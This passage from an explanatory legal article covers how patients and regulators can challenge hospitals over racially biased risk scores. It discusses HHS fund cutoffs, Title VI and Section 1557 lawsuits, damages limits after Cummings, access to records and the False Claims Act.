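The effect on patients' health is less certain. Economists Douglas Almond, Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone linked hospital integration to a sharp fall in deaths among Black infants in the rural South. D. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees later compared counties in five Deep South states by the date their hospitals qualified for Medicare, and found no effect on the gap between Black and white infant deaths. They suggest that some hospitals made only cosmetic changes. An inspector could see whether two patients shared a room but not whether they received unequal care, which is the kind of harm a biased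 risk score causes.

### Why HHS has rarely cut off funds since

The 1966 campaign relied on a deadline that no longer exists. Hospitals then wanted money they did not yet have, so the government only had to withhold approval. Today HHS would have to take away money a hospital already depends on, after a hearing and a report to Congress. Many hospitals would close as a result, and the patients HHS was trying to protect would be among those who lost their hospital. Both sides know this, so the threat is less believable than it was in 1966.

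The violations also became harder to see once hospitals no longer had separate wards, and the government did not keep its inspectors. Within two years it had moved their work to a department-wide civil rights office that was also responsible for schools. HHS's predecessor used the sanction freely against schools, starting about 600 proceedings against districts between 1964 and 1970, but then nearly stopped. In *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the department could not abandon enforcement altogether. The same court ended that litigation in 1990, when it held that private groups had no right to sue the government over how it enforced Title VI, so a patient today cannot realistically make OCR act.

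The present administration has been much more willing to stop payments, though it has not always followed the procedure in the regulation. In spring 2025 it froze or canceled about $400 million in grants and contracts at Columbia and more than $2 billion at Harvard, citing antisemitism. In September a federal judge in Boston, Allison Burroughs, ruled that the Harvard cuts violated the First Amendment and skipped steps that Title VI requires. The administration appealed. On September 29 OCR referred Harvard for suspension and debarment, according to a release in HHS's *OCR News Releases & Bulletins*. Debarment is a separate process that can bar an organization from new grants and contracts across the federal government, and it does not require the report to Congress that Title VI does. A hospital with large research grants is more vulnerable to these methods than one that depends on Medicare,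 because the government can freeze a grant more easily than it can stop paying for patients' care.

### Private lawsuits

A patient can sue under Title VI or Section 1557 without first complaining to OCR. She can sue a state hospital as well as a private one, because Congress removed the states' immunity from these claims in 1986. Her claim is against the hospital, since Title VI does not make individual doctors liable. After *Sandoval* she has to prove intentional discrimination. If she claims that an employee discriminated, she generally has to show that someone with authority to stop it knew and was deliberately indifferent. She does not have to show this if the hospital adopted a discriminatory formula as its own policy.

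Courts borrow the deadline for Title VI suits from each state's personal injury law, and it is usually two or three years. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act may give a patient longer. In *Vega-Ruiz v. Northwell Health* (2021), a disability case, the Second Circuit applied a general four-year federal limit to a claim that only the Affordable Care Act had made possible. Title VI already prohibited intentional race discrimination by a hospital, so a race claim might not qualify for the four-year limit, and a careful lawyer would file within the shorter deadline.

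#### What a patient can recover

*Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) sharply reduced the damages plaintiffs can recover in these suits. Jane Cummings, who was deaf and legally blind, sought physical therapy for back pain and asked a Texas clinic for a sign language interpreter. The clinic refused and suggested written notes, lip-reading or gestures. She sued for disability discrimination under Section 504 and Section 1557, mainly claiming humiliation and distress.

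The Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a law attached to federal money works like a contract. A recipient is liable only for remedies it could have expected when it took the money, and courts do not normally award emotional distress damages for breach of contract. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that contract law allows such damages when a breach is likely to cause distress, as with a botched funeral, and that discrimination belongs in that category. His argument is strong because distress is often the main injury that discrimination causes. But the majority's reasoning also covers Title VI, and the Court had already ruled out punitive damages in *Barnes v. Gorman* (2002).

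A patient can still recover financial losses. If missing the nurse program led to a hospital stay that cost her $1,500 in bills and $2,500 in lost wages, she can claim $4,000, but she must prove that a nurse would have prevented the stay. She cannot recover damages for fear or insult. Lower courts disagree about whether she can claim damages for the lost opportunity to join the program. She can ask for nominal damages, a token sum that recognizes a violation, and for her lawyers' fees if she wins.

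She can also ask for an order that the hospital stop using the score, but only if she is at risk of further harm, which is why Randall lost that part of his case when he received a kidney. A kidney patient has far larger financial losses than someone who missed a nurse's phone calls, since years of extra dialysis can mean years of lost earnings. This helps explain why the transplant cases have found lawyers.

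Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, is not subject to the *Cummings* limit. It bans race discrimination in making and enforcing contracts, applies to private companies whether or not they take federal money, and allows both distress and punitive damages. A patient who pays a private hospital for care could use it, and it might apply to a vendor in an unusual case. But discrimination is harder to prove under Section 1981, because the Supreme Court held in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) that a plaintiff must show she would have been treated differently but for her race. State law can also help. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, for instance, sets minimum damages of $4,000 for each violation.

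#### Finding out that an algorithm was involved

Few patients get as far as choosing between these laws, because nobody tells them that a score was involved. A patient turned away at the hospital door knows it happened, but a woman passed over by the nurse program gets no phone call and may not know the program exists. The decision-tool rule requires the hospital to check its tools but not to tell patients about them.

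The kidney cases were exceptional because the transplant network required programs in 2023 to notify their candidates about the correction of waiting times, so patients received a letter about the adjustment that had delayed them. Patients get no comparable notice about a cost score. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 requires health care providers to disclose when they use AI in a patient's care, but a general notice of that kind would not tell the patient her score or whom it favored.

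Medical privacy law gives her a better tool. Patients have a right to see the records a hospital uses to make decisions about them, usually within 30 days. If the hospital used a risk score to decide whether to call her, she has a good argument that the score is one of those records. OCR enforces this right regularly and settled a case about it with Azul Vision, an eye care company, on August 27, according to its *OCR News Releases & Bulletins*. But the right covers only her own records, so she might learn that she scored 71 without learning that white patients with the same illnesses scored 85.

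In a lawsuit, the hospital has to hand over such data only after the case survives a motion to dismiss. But since *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the complaint itself has to contain facts that make intentional discrimination plausible, and a single score is not enough. The facts have to come from another source, such as a researcher who studied the product, an employee like the analyst, or the file of a closed OCR investigation, which she can request under the Freedom of Information Act. Access to that file is the best practical reason to file with OCR, even if she expects little from it. She should still watch the deadline for suing, because a pending OCR complaint does not normally pause it.

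### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to stop fraud by Civil War suppliers, penalizes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each claim. A private person with inside knowledge can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, usually 15 to 30 percent.

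Hospitals promise to obey Title VI when they take Medicare money. If a hospital makes that promise while knowingly discriminating, the government can argue that its bills were false. In May 2025 the Justice Department set up a Civil Rights Fraud Initiative to bring such cases. Its main targets are recipients that tolerate antisemitism or run diversity programs that the department considers illegal. Executive Order 14173, which President Trump signed in January 2025, had already told agencies to make grant recipients certify that they run no illegal diversity programs and agree that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them.

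That agreement is there because of *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager died after treatment by unqualified staff at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents sued under the Act. The Supreme Court held that a provider can commit fraud by billing while hiding a violation, but only if the violation would have mattered to the government's decision to pay. If the government knew of the violation and kept paying, that is strong evidence that the violation did not matter.

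A hospital that used the old kidney equation would have a good defense on this point, because federal officials knew for years that laboratories adjusted results by race, and Medicare kept paying. A case over the cost score would be even weaker, because since July the hospital's promise to obey Title VI no longer covers unintended effects, and a hospital that did not intend to discriminate has not lied by making it. A whistleblower might sue over claims from before July, when the promise did cover unintended effects, since the False Claims Act generally allows six years to sue. But the government had hardly enforced the rules on unintended effects, and it can ask a court to dismiss a whistleblower's case that it does not support.

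A hospital takes a greater risk if it closes a racial gap by treating patients differently by race. If it lowered the nurse program's cut-off only for Black patients and then certified that it ran no illegal diversity programs, the Initiative would have close to a textbook case against it.

No public case under the Initiative appears to accuse a hospital of race discrimination in patient care. The best-known health care inquiries of this period concern gender transition treatment for minors. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that provide it, in an investigation of possible fraud and false statements. In September a federal judge in Boston blocked the subpoena to Boston Children's Hospital, finding that the department had issued it for an improper purpose. The subpoenas concerned billing and drug promotion and did not depend on a promise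 to obey Title VI. But such a subpoena can cost a hospital a great deal before anyone proves anything, and the potential damages add to the pressure to settle. For the hypothetical hospital with $80 million a year from Medicare Part A, the government could open by claiming three times that amount for each year of false promises. Many hospitals would rather settle than test that figure in court.
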